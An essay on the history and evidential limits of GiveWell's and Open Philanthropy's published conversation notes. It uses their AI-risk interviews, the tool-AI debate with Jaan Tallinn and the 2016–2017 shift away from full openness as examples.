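# Published Conversation Notes at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

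## How GiveWell came to publish notes from its conversations, 2007 to 2012

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Its staff research charities, recommend a few of them to donors, and publish the analysis behind each recommendation. For years they also published conversation notes, which summarized the main points that an expert, a charity employee or a grantee made in a call or meeting. They published the notes only with that person's approval. The notes cover subjects from malaria nets to, in later years, risks from AI.

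Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to *Good Ventures*, a Stanford business school case study by Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray (2015), the couple created it in May 2011, and Tuna made transparency and the sharing of knowledge core parts of its work. That September, Karnofsky introduced GiveWell Labs, a new research programme at GiveWell, in *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (2011). The programme became a partnership with Good Ventures, and in August 2014 it was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project, as Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. Open Philanthropy makes grants, and for most of its history the money has come mainly from Good Ventures. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and has called itself Coefficient Giving since November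 2025.

### The 2007 argument for openness

Karnofsky made the case for openness in GiveWell's first year, mostly by attacking foundations that lacked it. In *True Experts?*, a GiveWell post of 13 December 2007, he asked why an outsider should believe that a respected philanthropist is good at philanthropy. A foundation spends its money on other people, and unless someone pays for a study, it may never find out whether they benefited. Karnofsky compared this to buying stocks for decades without checking the price. He allowed that some foundations might well study their results and learn from them, but said they shared so little that outsiders couldn't tell a group of experts from an old boys' club. In the comments, he put the chance that it was an old boys' club at about 55 percent.

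Two weeks later, in GiveWell's *Transparency, measurement, humility*, he wrote more bluntly that large foundations made multimillion-dollar decisions and kept their data and reasoning confidential, which he called "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time." He argued that deciding where to give involves so many judgment calls that even Bill Gates would do better with more outside perspectives.

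Karnofsky later changed his mind about much of this. More than nine years after the 2007 post, he described the thinking behind it in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*. He had thought that insight on any topic is widely spread, and that nobody can predict who will have something useful to say. He therefore believed the best way to reach the truth was to publish one's views in as much detail and to as many people as possible, and invite replies. He had also thought that foundations risked little by doing this, because they do not answer to the public.

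Readers of the 2007 post objected at once. One pointed out that Gates already had advisory boards, staff and a long list of people to consult. Another thought that an open invitation would bring Gates a flood of scams and bad advice that would not be worth sorting through. Karnofsky agreed that Gates was a poor example, and said that he had overstated the value of feedback compared with the other thing that secrecy destroys, the chance to help individual donors. So there were two arguments for openness from the start, that publishing brings in criticism and that it gives donors information they could not get for themselves. The second can apply even when the first does not, because a page that draws no useful comments may still help a donor decide.

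### Why conversations were harder to share than documents

A charity's research director had asked GiveWell to make more site visits. Carl Shulman, another commenter on the 2007 post, wondered why the charity could not simply put its statements in writing, since GiveWell could then show them to every donor. GiveWell could not share spoken statements that way, he noted, without an audio tape and "cumbersome transcription."

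GiveWell's early evidence came from grant applications, other papers that charities sent in, and academic studies, and staff posted whatever they could. As GiveWell became better known, more people agreed to talk, and by 2012 phone calls and meetings had become a much larger part of its research. According to GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations*, posted on 11 October 2012, staff learned things from conversations that they did not learn from documents, but it was much less clear how to show anyone else what they had learned. The post is the main account of how GiveWell came to publish its notes.

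Publishing documents was sometimes difficult too. GiveWell's review of VisionSpring, an eyeglasses charity, listed a set of audited accounts that GiveWell had no permission to publish. But phone calls were harder to publish, because someone had to write them up first and the person at the other end may have been thinking aloud, whereas a document's author has already settled on the wording.

GiveWell at first published nearly raw records of its conversations. For its 2008 and 2009 conversations about international aid, it posted audio recordings or approximate transcripts where it had them.

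### Trial and error

In the early years, GiveWell's staff wrote up conversations that had been particularly informative, then asked the other person about publishing the notes. They always offered the person a chance to edit the notes first, because they wanted to share the person's knowledge and did not need a word-for-word record. This worked with VisionSpring in 2009, but in a couple of other cases people complained that they felt "ambushed," in GiveWell's paraphrase. They said they had spoken frankly because they did not know GiveWell might want to publish anything.

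GiveWell had sometimes waited until after a call to ask for permission to publish notes from it. This caused problems, so it decided always to ask beforehand. Staff also began cleaning up their notes before sending them out for review, which left the person they had spoken with less to correct and made approval more likely.

That fixed the complaints but added to the work. As the number of calls grew, writing, cleaning up and sending notes took more and more staff time. GiveWell could not easily give the job to a specialist, because the writer generally had to have been present for the conversation.

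GiveWell considered publishing the recordings themselves, which would have saved that labour, but in the few cases where staff had suggested it, the idea generally made people uncomfortable. William Easterly, an economist at New York University and a well-known critic of foreign aid, was an exception. GiveWell settled on recordings for internal use only and had one staff member transcribe them afterwards, so researchers on the call could listen instead of typing.

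At one point GiveWell tried sending people full transcripts of their conversations, but people disliked having so much to read and edit. The note-taker learned instead to write concise notes of the main points, which people would probably approve with few changes. GiveWell presented this as a gain in efficiency, and it surely was. But it also means the note-taker was getting better at anticipating what speakers would be happy to see in public, and readers can't know what was left out as a result.

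### The procedure and the approval rule

By October 2012 the procedure ran as follows:

1. While arranging a call, GiveWell sent a standard request by email. It explained that GiveWell wanted to share its research so that others could learn from it, and asked to take notes for its website, "pending your review and approval."
2. The same email asked for permission to record the call, for internal use only.
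3. After the call, a staff member turned the recording into notes.
4. GiveWell sent the notes to the person it had interviewed, who could change them, keep parts confidential, or refuse publication altogether.
5. GiveWell put the approved notes on a public conversations page.

GiveWell's approval rule was its promise to let people edit, withhold or veto the notes from their conversations. GiveWell explained that "we never want to create a disincentive for people to speak frankly." An expert who knows she can strike out anything later has less reason to be guarded during the call, so GiveWell's staff may learn more, though the public sees only what she leaves in.

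The rule also means that a published note is best read as a statement the interviewee was willing to stand behind. GiveWell explained on an older version of its conversations page that some notes had changed after the conversation to correct errors, remove confidential information or add new information. A note may therefore omit things the person said on the call and include things that nobody said.

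Good Ventures was involved from early on. In June 2012 GiveWell listed an interest in more transparent giving among the values it shared with the new foundation and relatively few others. Good Ventures helped write the standard request and used it in its own emails. In *Notes from Key Conversations*, it explained its reasons with the hypothesis that many donors would make better decisions if donors and charities published more honest, detailed information about their work and its results. The foundation had by then gathered summaries of more than 20 conversations with charities, academics and large foundations, and it thanked GiveWell for showing that such openness was possible.

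GiveWell wrote in the 2012 post, without giving figures, that the "vast majority" of its conversations now led to public notes, and that the effects on staff time and relationships were manageable. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) similarly says that around 2014, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation it had with experts. Both claims come from the organisations themselves, and outsiders could not check them because they could not count the conversations that produced no notes. GiveWell published many notes, listing two dozen sets from conversations and site visits between 2011 and 2020 under the Against Malaria Foundation alone.

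Much of the growth came from GiveWell Labs. In an August 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published as *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses* (Muehlhauser 2013), Karnofsky said that the Labs staff were learning more from conversations and less from published studies than GiveWell traditionally had, and that the volume of notes had "increased dramatically." He said that all of GiveWell's public writing together took perhaps half of its research time, and that sharing notes had led to some awkward situations with outsiders. He thought older organisations would find the change harder, since they would have to win over all the third parties they already worked with. But he also said that he would want nearly as much writing even if no outsider could read it, because it made the staff think more clearly and helped new employees catch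 up.

### What a note looks like

GiveWell's *Conversations with The END Fund, February 3 and 17, 2017* (2017) is a good example of the mature form. The END Fund pays for the treatment of neglected tropical diseases such as intestinal worms and river blindness. The note begins with the participants and their job titles: four people from the END Fund and one GiveWell analyst, Natalie Crispin. In a disclaimer, GiveWell then states that it compiled the notes and that they give an overview of the major points the END Fund's staff made. A one-sentence summary comes next, followed by nine pages of material under headings for 19 countries and the World Food Programme. The last line links to GiveWell's other conversations.

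Most of the content is detail that a donor would struggle to find elsewhere. In Angola, the END Fund had spent about $5.9 million on programmes in six of the 18 provinces. It knew of no other funder for this work there, and said it would expand to the remaining 12 provinces if it had the money. Some of the detail is unfavourable to the charity. The section on Zimbabwe cites a paper reporting that treating five diseases together can cost 41 percent less than treating each separately, but adds that combining two of the treatments in Zimbabwe had not made the deworming programme any cheaper. A few figures probably did not come from the calls. One grant for work in Yemen appears as "roughly $479,304", which looks more like a number taken from a spreadsheet during the review.

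Crispin's questions do not appear anywhere, though an older style of note did include the questions asked. Open Philanthropy's *Meeting on May 16, 2012 between the Omidyar Network, Good Ventures and GiveWell* (2012) is written as a dialogue in which Tuna and Hassenfeld question staff of the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's co-founder. Hassenfeld pointed out that randomised trials of microfinance had not found large effects on borrowers' living standards. Matt Bannick, the managing partner, replied that nobody should expect a $50 loan to show big effects within two years. Hassenfeld also asked how the network knew that a chain of private schools it had backed in Kenya had caused its pupils' good results. One of the network's staff thought the inference reasonable because nearby public schools drew on the same families, and another said that a randomised trial would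 take too much time and money. Readers can judge those answers because the note includes the questions. The END Fund's summary is quicker to read and was presumably easier to approve, but it does not show whether anyone challenged what was said.

### What readers could do with the notes

GiveWell's review of VisionSpring lists a representative's "phone conversation with GiveWell, May 2009" among its sources. On its own, a citation like this shows only that a call took place, so the reader has to trust that GiveWell understood the speaker and reported the relevant part.

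Published notes let readers check some of GiveWell's claims. Karnofsky told Muehlhauser that the basis of every statement on GiveWell's research pages should be clear, whether a guess, a longer argument elsewhere, a document or a conversation. For documents and conversations, GiveWell used footnotes and generally tried to include the key quotation as well as the reference. He believed that very few people had read everything GiveWell published, and did not think they needed to, because they could gain confidence by tracing a few claims back to their sources. For example, a reader checking a claim that the END Fund could use more money in Angola would see from the note that the claim rested on the word of the END Fund, which stood to receive the money. The reader might then look for someone with less at stake, since the conversations page listed independent experts and government officials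 as well as charities.

Publishing notes also let people respond to them. Open Philanthropy's *Dr. William Easterly conversation* (2012) records a discussion on 18 July between Easterly, two GiveWell staff and an unnamed funder. Easterly posted highlights from the notes. GiveWell then responded on 2 August in *Recent conversation with Bill Easterly* (2012), starting with the points on which it agreed with him, such as his scepticism about top-down aid. Anyone could now follow what had begun as a private call, which is close to what Karnofsky had asked of foundations in 2007.

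Other funders could use the same material to answer their own questions. GiveWell analyst Eliza Scheffler said in Camarena's *Transparency Chat*, an interview for a site about foundation transparency, that outsiders find it hard to learn from or criticise decisions made in private, and that GiveWell saw future foundations as a major part of its audience. A new foundation considering deworming could read the END Fund's account of 19 countries without asking the charity to repeat it. But if the foundation doubted a claim, it could trace it only as far as the approved note, because GiveWell kept the recordings private.

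## What the notes on AI risk contain, and what approval filters out

GiveWell's published conversations about AI go back to February 2011, when Karnofsky interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted the first AI with general abilities at or above the human level to be "friendly", meaning safe and good for people. GiveWell had no field trials to consult on this subject, so it relied heavily on what people told it.

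### The Singularity Institute and Jaan Tallinn, 2011

Karnofsky (2011) wrote up the interview as questions and answers. Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellowship programme, and some colleagues described its activities and finances. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They even gave the salaries of four named employees. Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to more activity. They answered that they had no immediate plans for more funding, although a project to build friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year.

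Karnofsky's views take up much of the note. He agreed that unfriendly AI was a risk to humanity's survival, but he doubted that the institute had the right team, because it had few patents, technical publications or commercial products. The staff replied that publishing general insights about how to build such an AI could be dangerous. Karnofsky thought a team with rare insights could apply them to something harmless, such as speech recognition.

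Some corrections are still visible in margin comments. Murray added that he assumed outreach on AI safety was also a significant goal. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, supplied the exact receipts for 2009, and Karnofsky explained that the other figures were unchanged because both sides had agreed to publish rough estimates.

An organisation may not stand behind a note even when several of its people have checked it. In the online discussion *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI*, one commenter thought the interviewee seemed unprepared, and another was disappointed that the institute had no definite plan for more money. People at the institute later complained that Murray had not represented its positions well. Karnofsky replied that Michael Vassar, another employee, had arranged the meeting, and that Murray, Willey and Vassar had all sent corrections.

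The staff had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as one of their most impressive supporters, and Karnofsky said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a paraphrased transcript of their phone call on 10 May, together with about six weeks of emails. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that the institute's concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply at all to what actually happened.

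Most of the emails are about a single disagreement. Karnofsky imagined a very capable AI that worked like Google Maps:

1. The user tells the program what he wants.
2. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action.
3. It scores every outcome against the user's goal.
4. It displays the action with the best score, and does nothing else.

Karnofsky saw no reason why this program would act on its own suggestions, just as Google Maps does not drive the car. He thought it would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but that research on friendliness would not reduce that danger. Tallinn answered that anyone could turn the program into an independent agent by adding a short loop to carry out its suggestions. He also expected competing developers to ask it for improvements to its own code.

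On 24 June Tallinn listed three things that Karnofsky's position seemed to require: the first general AI would be of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody could use it to build a different kind. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent. Karnofsky said that this was not exactly his position, and that he thought narrower AI systems were more likely to make the institute's work obsolete first. He concluded that they differed mainly over philosophy and how people would behave, and much less over computer science.

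Publishing the exchange let others join in. A commenter on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* argued that a program which predicts the effects of each answer and then picks the best one is already an agent. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute that included an argument about "tool" AI. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet clearly answered in writing.

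### Three computer scientists, 2014

By 2014 GiveWell was writing summaries instead of dialogues. Alexander Berger, a senior research analyst, interviewed three computer science professors between February and April. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who advised GiveWell, joined him for two of the calls.

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) covers long-term risk more than any of the other notes. Russell teaches at Berkeley and co-wrote a leading AI textbook. He thought the economic incentives to improve AI were immense, since a marginal improvement to an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. He thought the likely result was a race to improve and deploy the technology, similar to the development of nuclear weapons, and that regulators might struggle to keep up.

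Russell gave several reasons why his colleagues paid little attention to long-term risk. Science fiction, and a fringe that usually lacked strong technical credentials, had made the subject look unserious. Many researchers took warnings as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. The field also had no single international body to set standards, and thinking about abstract risks took time away from current projects. Russell believed his colleagues had misjudged that trade-off, because society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if it seemed safe.

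He saw the lack of a technical framework as the main obstacle. Designers could write a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the AI can choose the best, but it was unclear how to do this without the risk that the AI would make unacceptable decisions. They could instead train the AI with rewards (reinforcement learning), but they would face much the same problem in defining when it earns a reward.

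Russell proposed a retreat of one or two weeks for about a dozen researchers. Publishing a framework and getting some useful results would then probably take a few years. After that, government funders such as the National Science Foundation might pay for a full research programme, but he thought they were unlikely to do so earlier. This was useful advice for a philanthropist because Russell suggested a cheap first step and explained why public money would probably not cover it.

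The other two professors were more sceptical. Most of GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014) is about privacy, data sharing and computer viruses. Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, partly because researchers had few incentives to build an AI that might threaten society. Russell saw the incentives very differently, but the two views are compatible, since a company may have strong reasons to build a powerful system without wanting to build a dangerous one. Neither note shows whether Berger put one man's argument to the other.

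In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), Dietterich, of Oregon State University, saw no evidence that machines were likely to improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. He pointed out that most learning systems eventually run out of memory. CALO, an assistant funded by the US military, could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. He would still have been happy for a foundation to fund meetings on AI safety between computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists. Russell and Dietterich disagreed about the danger, but both told a potential funder to start by bringing people together.

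Mitchell and Russell also suggested whom GiveWell should speak to next. Dietterich was on Mitchell's list, and GiveWell interviewed him about ten weeks later. These lists give readers some idea of how GiveWell found its experts, which the summaries otherwise leave out.

### The Christiano note

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) is less than a page long. Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley and later became known for his work on training AI with human feedback. Nick Beckstead, an Open Philanthropy research analyst, spoke with him, and the note consists of three points:

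- Faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but it might also help with other existential risks, so Christiano was highly uncertain about the overall effect.
- If a funder concerned about safety started to fund AI work, its entry would probably reduce the risks, even if some of that work sped AI up. The funder might push the field in a more safety-oriented direction.
- Christiano favoured general improvements to the field, such as bringing in more talented researchers.

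The point about funders mattered a great deal to the organisation that published it, because Open Philanthropy was about to become the kind of funder Christiano described. It had named AI risk a priority cause in March 2015, two months before the call, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Christiano's answer was encouraging, but the only reason in the note is that the funder might influence the field. A reader cannot tell how much influence he had in mind, or how much faster progress would have to be before the harm outweighed the benefit. The note is good evidence of Christiano's view in May 2015, but it gives others little help in judging whether he was right.

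### How GiveWell used the conversations in 2015

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published in August 2015, presented Open Philanthropy's research on the subject. It was a cause report, a short investigation to help decide whether an area deserved more work. GiveWell's staff wrote that they had learned about recent progress in AI mainly from conversations with researchers. They had also looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risks, including by contacting senior computer scientists. They added that "not all notes are public, but we provide the ones that are."

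They used the published notes sparingly. One footnote quotes the Russell note on utility functions and rewards to show that Russell shared some of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concerns. Another cites Beckstead's notes for the £700,000 budget of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Readers can open both notes to check these citations.

Many other claims rested on unpublished conversations. Ten of the report's 51 footnotes refer at least partly to private discussions, mostly with Amodei and Steinhardt, who were by then scientific advisers to Open Philanthropy. In two of these footnotes, the staff explained that their reasoning "cannot be easily summarized" and came from reading and many informal conversations. One of the judgements they explained this way was central to the case for worrying about AI. It held that there was no clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoided all problems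 of control. The advisers reviewed and approved the wording of several paragraphs, which protects them from misquotation but doesn't show readers the discussions that led to the conclusions.

GiveWell listed the Mitchell and Dietterich notes among its sources, but no footnote quotes either of them. The staff pointed to an online debate about Bostrom's book as representative of the arguments against taking the risks seriously, and found those arguments largely unconvincing. They did give some weight to a 2015 open letter, signed by many researchers including Mitchell and Dietterich, that called for more work on making AI robust and beneficial. The staff admitted they were unsure how many signatories really worried about losing control of AI. Readers could check this against the two published notes, which show that at least two signatories had been doubtful a year earlier.

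### Others who published notes

Beckstead started publishing notes on his own website before he joined Open Philanthropy, while he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He followed the example of GiveWell and Good Ventures, using the same terms of review and approval, and hoped more people would do the same.

His format had some advantages over GiveWell's. For most conversations, he stated the purpose of the call, why he had chosen that person, and whether they already knew each other. Readers can therefore see that he looked for disagreement. For example, when he looked into whether people could ever colonise space, he spoke to Robert Zubrin, an advocate of settling Mars, and then to the science fiction writer Charles Stross, whom others had recommended as one of the best-informed pessimists. He also posted audio of some conversations, which GiveWell did not normally do.

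MIRI, the subject of GiveWell's early interview, also published a conversation. In October 2013, Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met Muehlhauser and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI released a 62-page transcript, edited for clarity and "to protect the privacy of some content" (MIRI, 2014). It is much blunter than GiveWell's summaries. Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about things MIRI was doing that they thought were a bad strategy.

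A second meeting led to the 41-page transcript in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014). Karnofsky wrote the summary, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky edited it. Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) also published "a heavily edited version" of an email discussion, and warned that the editing might have introduced errors of continuity. By contrast, in a later MIRI series, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing on a chat server, and the editors changed the text as little as possible. Light editing is easier with typed messages because the participants have already chosen their words.

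### How approval changes the evidence

Readers can rarely find out what a speaker changed in a note, but the Tallinn exchange includes emails about the editing. On 12 May 2011 Karnofsky wrote that, according to his own notes, Tallinn had said on the phone that it was very important to prevent a "hard takeoff" if possible, meaning an advance in AI so sudden that people have no time to react. In his edited version, Tallinn said only that people should think about all the possible forms. Karnofsky asked whether the change was deliberate.

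Tallinn explained that he had replaced the point with a more precise one, that hard takeoffs are dangerous because nobody can correct or reverse them. He offered to add that there would be no time to react, but the published transcript does not include this. The change looks like an honest attempt at accuracy, but it turned a call to prevent hard takeoffs into an explanation of why they are dangerous. Outsiders would not have known about the change if the two men had published only the transcript.

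Missing questions are a more common problem. The Mitchell note includes GiveWell's question about extremely intelligent AI, so a reader can see that GiveWell raised the topic. The Russell note contains no questions, so a reader can't tell whether Russell came to the call eager to propose a retreat or Berger asked what a philanthropist could usefully fund. Open Philanthropy did better in August 2015, when it asked two people which computer security research might need decades of work before AI became much more advanced. It printed the full question in its introductions to the conversations with Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (Open Philanthropy (2015)) and with Steinhardt (Open Philanthropy (2015)), so readers could compare the answers.

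If someone refuses publication, readers usually see no sign of the conversation. Mitchell and Russell both told GiveWell to speak to Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. The cause report lists no notes from a conversation with Horvitz. An outsider cannot tell whether GiveWell never contacted him, he was too busy, or he talked and then declined to publish.

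This matters most if critics refuse more often than supporters do. Here is an invented example. A funder asks ten people about a possible grantee, and six are favourable and four critical. Suppose that 90 percent of the favourable people and 40 percent of the critics approve publication. On average, the funder would publish the following:

| View of the grantee | People asked | Share who approve | Notes published, on average |
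|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Critical | 4 | 40% | 1.6 |
| Total | 10 | 70% | 7.0 |

About 77 percent of the published notes (5.4 out of 7) are favourable, although only 60 percent of the people were. Every note may still be accurate. The size of the distortion depends on the ratio between the two groups' approval rates. If both groups approved half of their notes, the funder would publish fewer notes, but on average 60 percent of them would be favourable.

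A high overall approval rate limits how much refusals can skew the published notes. If nine of the ten people approved and the one who refused was a critic, six of the nine notes would be favourable, or 67 percent. In 2012 GiveWell said that the vast majority of its conversations led to public notes, which is reassuring if it also held for the subject in question. For AI, GiveWell said only that some notes were not public, without saying how many.

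Two of the three professors in the 2014 notes had doubts about AI risk and let GiveWell publish them, so the notes do not suggest that approval removed such doubts. Dietterich expressed a similar view in public. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015) reported that he thought mistakes, breakdowns and cyber attacks were more realistic dangers than machines running amok. An expert has little reason to withhold approval from an opinion he would happily give to a journalist.

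Criticism of particular organisations in the three notes is mild. Russell thought that one society discussed risk only "in broad brushstrokes", and Dietterich said that Horvitz's panel, on which he had sat, "did not produce many concrete results." Beckstead's website has a clearer example of material being left out. He and others interviewed the founders of Effective Fundraising, a new charity they were thinking of supporting, and posted the recording without the part in which they discussed second-hand opinions of the charity. Beckstead disclosed the cut, so listeners knew what kind of material was missing, but a donor would probably have wanted to hear it.

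Some experts also had a reason to be careful about what they let Open Philanthropy publish, because they might one day want a grant from it. In 2016 it supported a new research centre that built on Russell's interests, as *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* reported. Nothing in Russell's note suggests that he was seeking money, and he was an obvious person to fund.

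The argument for the approval rule is that without a veto, people would speak less frankly or refuse to talk, and there might be no record at all. This seems right for most of these conversations. The Singularity Institute, for example, probably would not have gone through its employees' salaries with someone who had promised it no say over the published notes.

The argument supports the veto, but GiveWell could have kept it and still told readers more. For each investigation, it could have published how many people it spoke to and how many declined to have notes published. In a large enough group, this would not have identified anyone, and readers could have worked out how much the missing notes might change their conclusions.

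## Why Open Philanthropy narrowed its openness, 2014 to 2017

In 2007, Karnofsky attributed the secrecy of large foundations to arrogance. In September 2014, a month after GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, he wrote in *Challenges of Transparency* (Karnofsky 2014) that he no longer found it mysterious that so few funders explained their decisions, because he had learned how much work it took. He still thought the work was worthwhile, but two years later he changed his mind about how much of it Open Philanthropy should do.

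### What openness cost in 2014

Publishing took extra work partly because GiveWell had to protect its reputation. Karnofsky expected readers to check only a few claims, but GiveWell could not predict which ones, so all of them had to be sound. Before GiveWell published most pages, a staff member who had not worked on the page checked it statement by statement.

An invented example shows why this standard is demanding. Suppose one in 20 of GiveWell's claims had poor support. A reader who checked ten claims at random would have about a 40 percent chance of finding a bad one. If five readers each checked ten different claims, the chance that at least one reader would find a bad claim rises to about 92 percent. A few diligent readers can therefore protect many others if they share what they find.

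Decisions about giving also involve a lot of guesswork, which can look bad in print. One funder told Karnofsky that they kept their reasoning private because it fell short of academic standards. GiveWell instead published its guesses and labeled them as such, but this took careful writing.

Openness could also put charities at risk. GiveWell could hardly write about its own mistakes without writing about the organisations it had recommended, and the risk of working with GiveWell might keep good organisations away. GiveWell therefore let charities comment on drafts, which sometimes led to weeks or months of negotiation. Charities could also take back any information that was not yet public. A charity under review could even withdraw after seeing a draft, and GiveWell would then publish only that the charity had declined to take part.

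GiveWell was also reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable. Staff revised the wording until it conveyed the important parts of their view and worried the grantee less. This gave grantees some influence over how GiveWell expressed its verdicts, which is more troubling than letting an expert edit a summary of her own remarks.

Some of the effort was needed only because openness was so rare. Charities knew how to respond when a funder asked for a budget, but a request to publish surprised them, and senior staff on both sides often had to discuss it at length. Karnofsky thought that GiveWell could be just as open with far less effort if openness were even moderately common.

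He still thought the benefits outweighed these costs. He had already described two of the benefits to Muehlhauser in 2013, clearer thinking among the staff and readers' ability to check claims. He now also pointed out that grantees corrected the staff on key points, and that new donors had very little else to learn from. But he said GiveWell would seriously consider giving up its emphasis on transparency if it came to believe it could do more good that way.

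### The change in 2016

In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) argued for different levels of openness at the two organisations. GiveWell recommended charities to the public and looked for ones it could justify with public, checkable information, so he thought it should keep explaining nearly everything. Open Philanthropy had stopped requiring such information so that it could consider riskier projects. He still wanted it to share far more than other funders did, but it would no longer try to explain every decision.

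He gave three reasons for the change:

- **Harder explanations.** Earlier that year, Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk, with help from many other people, and the posts still gave only a broad outline. Because general readers could not see the full case, they rarely offered useful criticism of it.
- **Controversy.** Opponents of a policy grant could use a public page to anticipate the grantee's plans, and some might harass the staff. On AI, Open Philanthropy risked looking alarmist to some people and obsessed with technology to others.
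- **A new way of writing about grants.** Programme officers, who investigate grants, used to write one document for both their colleagues and the public. They now wrote only for colleagues, and other staff produced the public version. This freed the officers' time, but each public page became an extra expense.

The new process weakened one of the arguments from 2014, since staff could now benefit from writing things down without publishing them. The argument from complexity is less convincing because it is partly self-reinforcing. If a funder explains less, outsiders have less to criticise, and the funder then has less reason to explain.

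Until then, Open Philanthropy had published detailed write-ups of most grants, with exceptions to save staff time or when a grantee was uncomfortable. It now planned to write in detail only about some, such as those that best represented its strategy. Most others would still appear in its public database with the date, amount and recipient. Karnofsky also began to use the word "openness" instead of "transparency", which he thought implied completeness.

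The rule for publishing conversation notes also changed. In 2012, the main filter had been the other person's approval. The new rule still required approval, but staff also had to think the conversation was interesting or would help people understand the staff's thinking.

Karnofsky added that programme officers tended not to publish notes from conversations with close contacts, because these were sometimes sensitive and usually had a lot of context behind them. They were more likely to publish when they investigated a particular question through a small number of conversations. The exception for close contacts is reasonable for any single call, since outsiders might not understand a summary of the twentieth discussion between two people who know each other well. But when a funder relies mainly on people it knows well, the exception leaves many of its conversations unpublished.

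### Advisers who were also friends

Open Philanthropy's work on AI shows the problem. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, one of its 2016 posts, Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. By this he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He wrote that AI risk would not have been such a high priority without this estimate.

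Karnofsky looked at expert surveys and trends in computing power, but gave much more weight to discussions with three technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. He acknowledged that all three were close friends and fairly early in their careers, and that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

The advisers and three other early-career researchers listed the main unsolved problems in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not, and discussed how researchers might solve them. Karnofsky concluded that the list was not clearly very long, and that no problem on it would clearly require decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' estimates suggested a chance of 10 percent or more. If they had given much lower odds, he could have done the same.

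Karnofsky did not publish the list and left the researchers to decide whether to publish it. He told readers that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations" and that he did not expect to convince them. To reach the same view of the unsolved problems, he said, readers would have to build their own trusting relationships with such advisers or become experts themselves.

The exception for close contacts therefore covered the conversations that mattered most. Readers would usually get no notes from Karnofsky's conversations with the friends whose estimates he relied on, though they might get notes from a single call with a stranger who had little influence on the decision.

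Karnofsky did try to get other opinions. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he reported that Open Philanthropy had asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not know well and held 25. Staff tried particularly hard to find sceptics. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, though most had not thought much about the subject. A couple were highly sceptical, and a few prominent researchers who Karnofsky suspected were sceptics declined to talk. He still worried that he was in an "echo chamber".

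The conversations were confidential, but the numbers allow a rough estimate of the share of strong sceptics. If two of the 25 researchers were strong sceptics, the share was 8 percent. If all ten of the missing researchers were too, it was 12 out of 35, or 34 percent. Even at the top of this wide range, most of the people Open Philanthropy approached were not strong sceptics.

Ties to advisers mattered again in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research company whose board Karnofsky was to join. Staff wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain fully why the grant was so much larger than their others on AI risk. Relying largely on their technical advisers' views, they considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two companies that best combined leading research, top talent and an explicit aim of building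 transformative AI.

Near the end of the page, staff disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, were also researchers at OpenAI. The two men shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The staff had also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations, but readers could not tell which advisers had vouched for OpenAI or what people without ties to it had thought. The grant page listed two OpenAI web pages and a blog post as sources, but no conversation notes. Readers knew that some of the advisers worked for OpenAI only because of the disclosure. None of this proves that the grant was a mistake.

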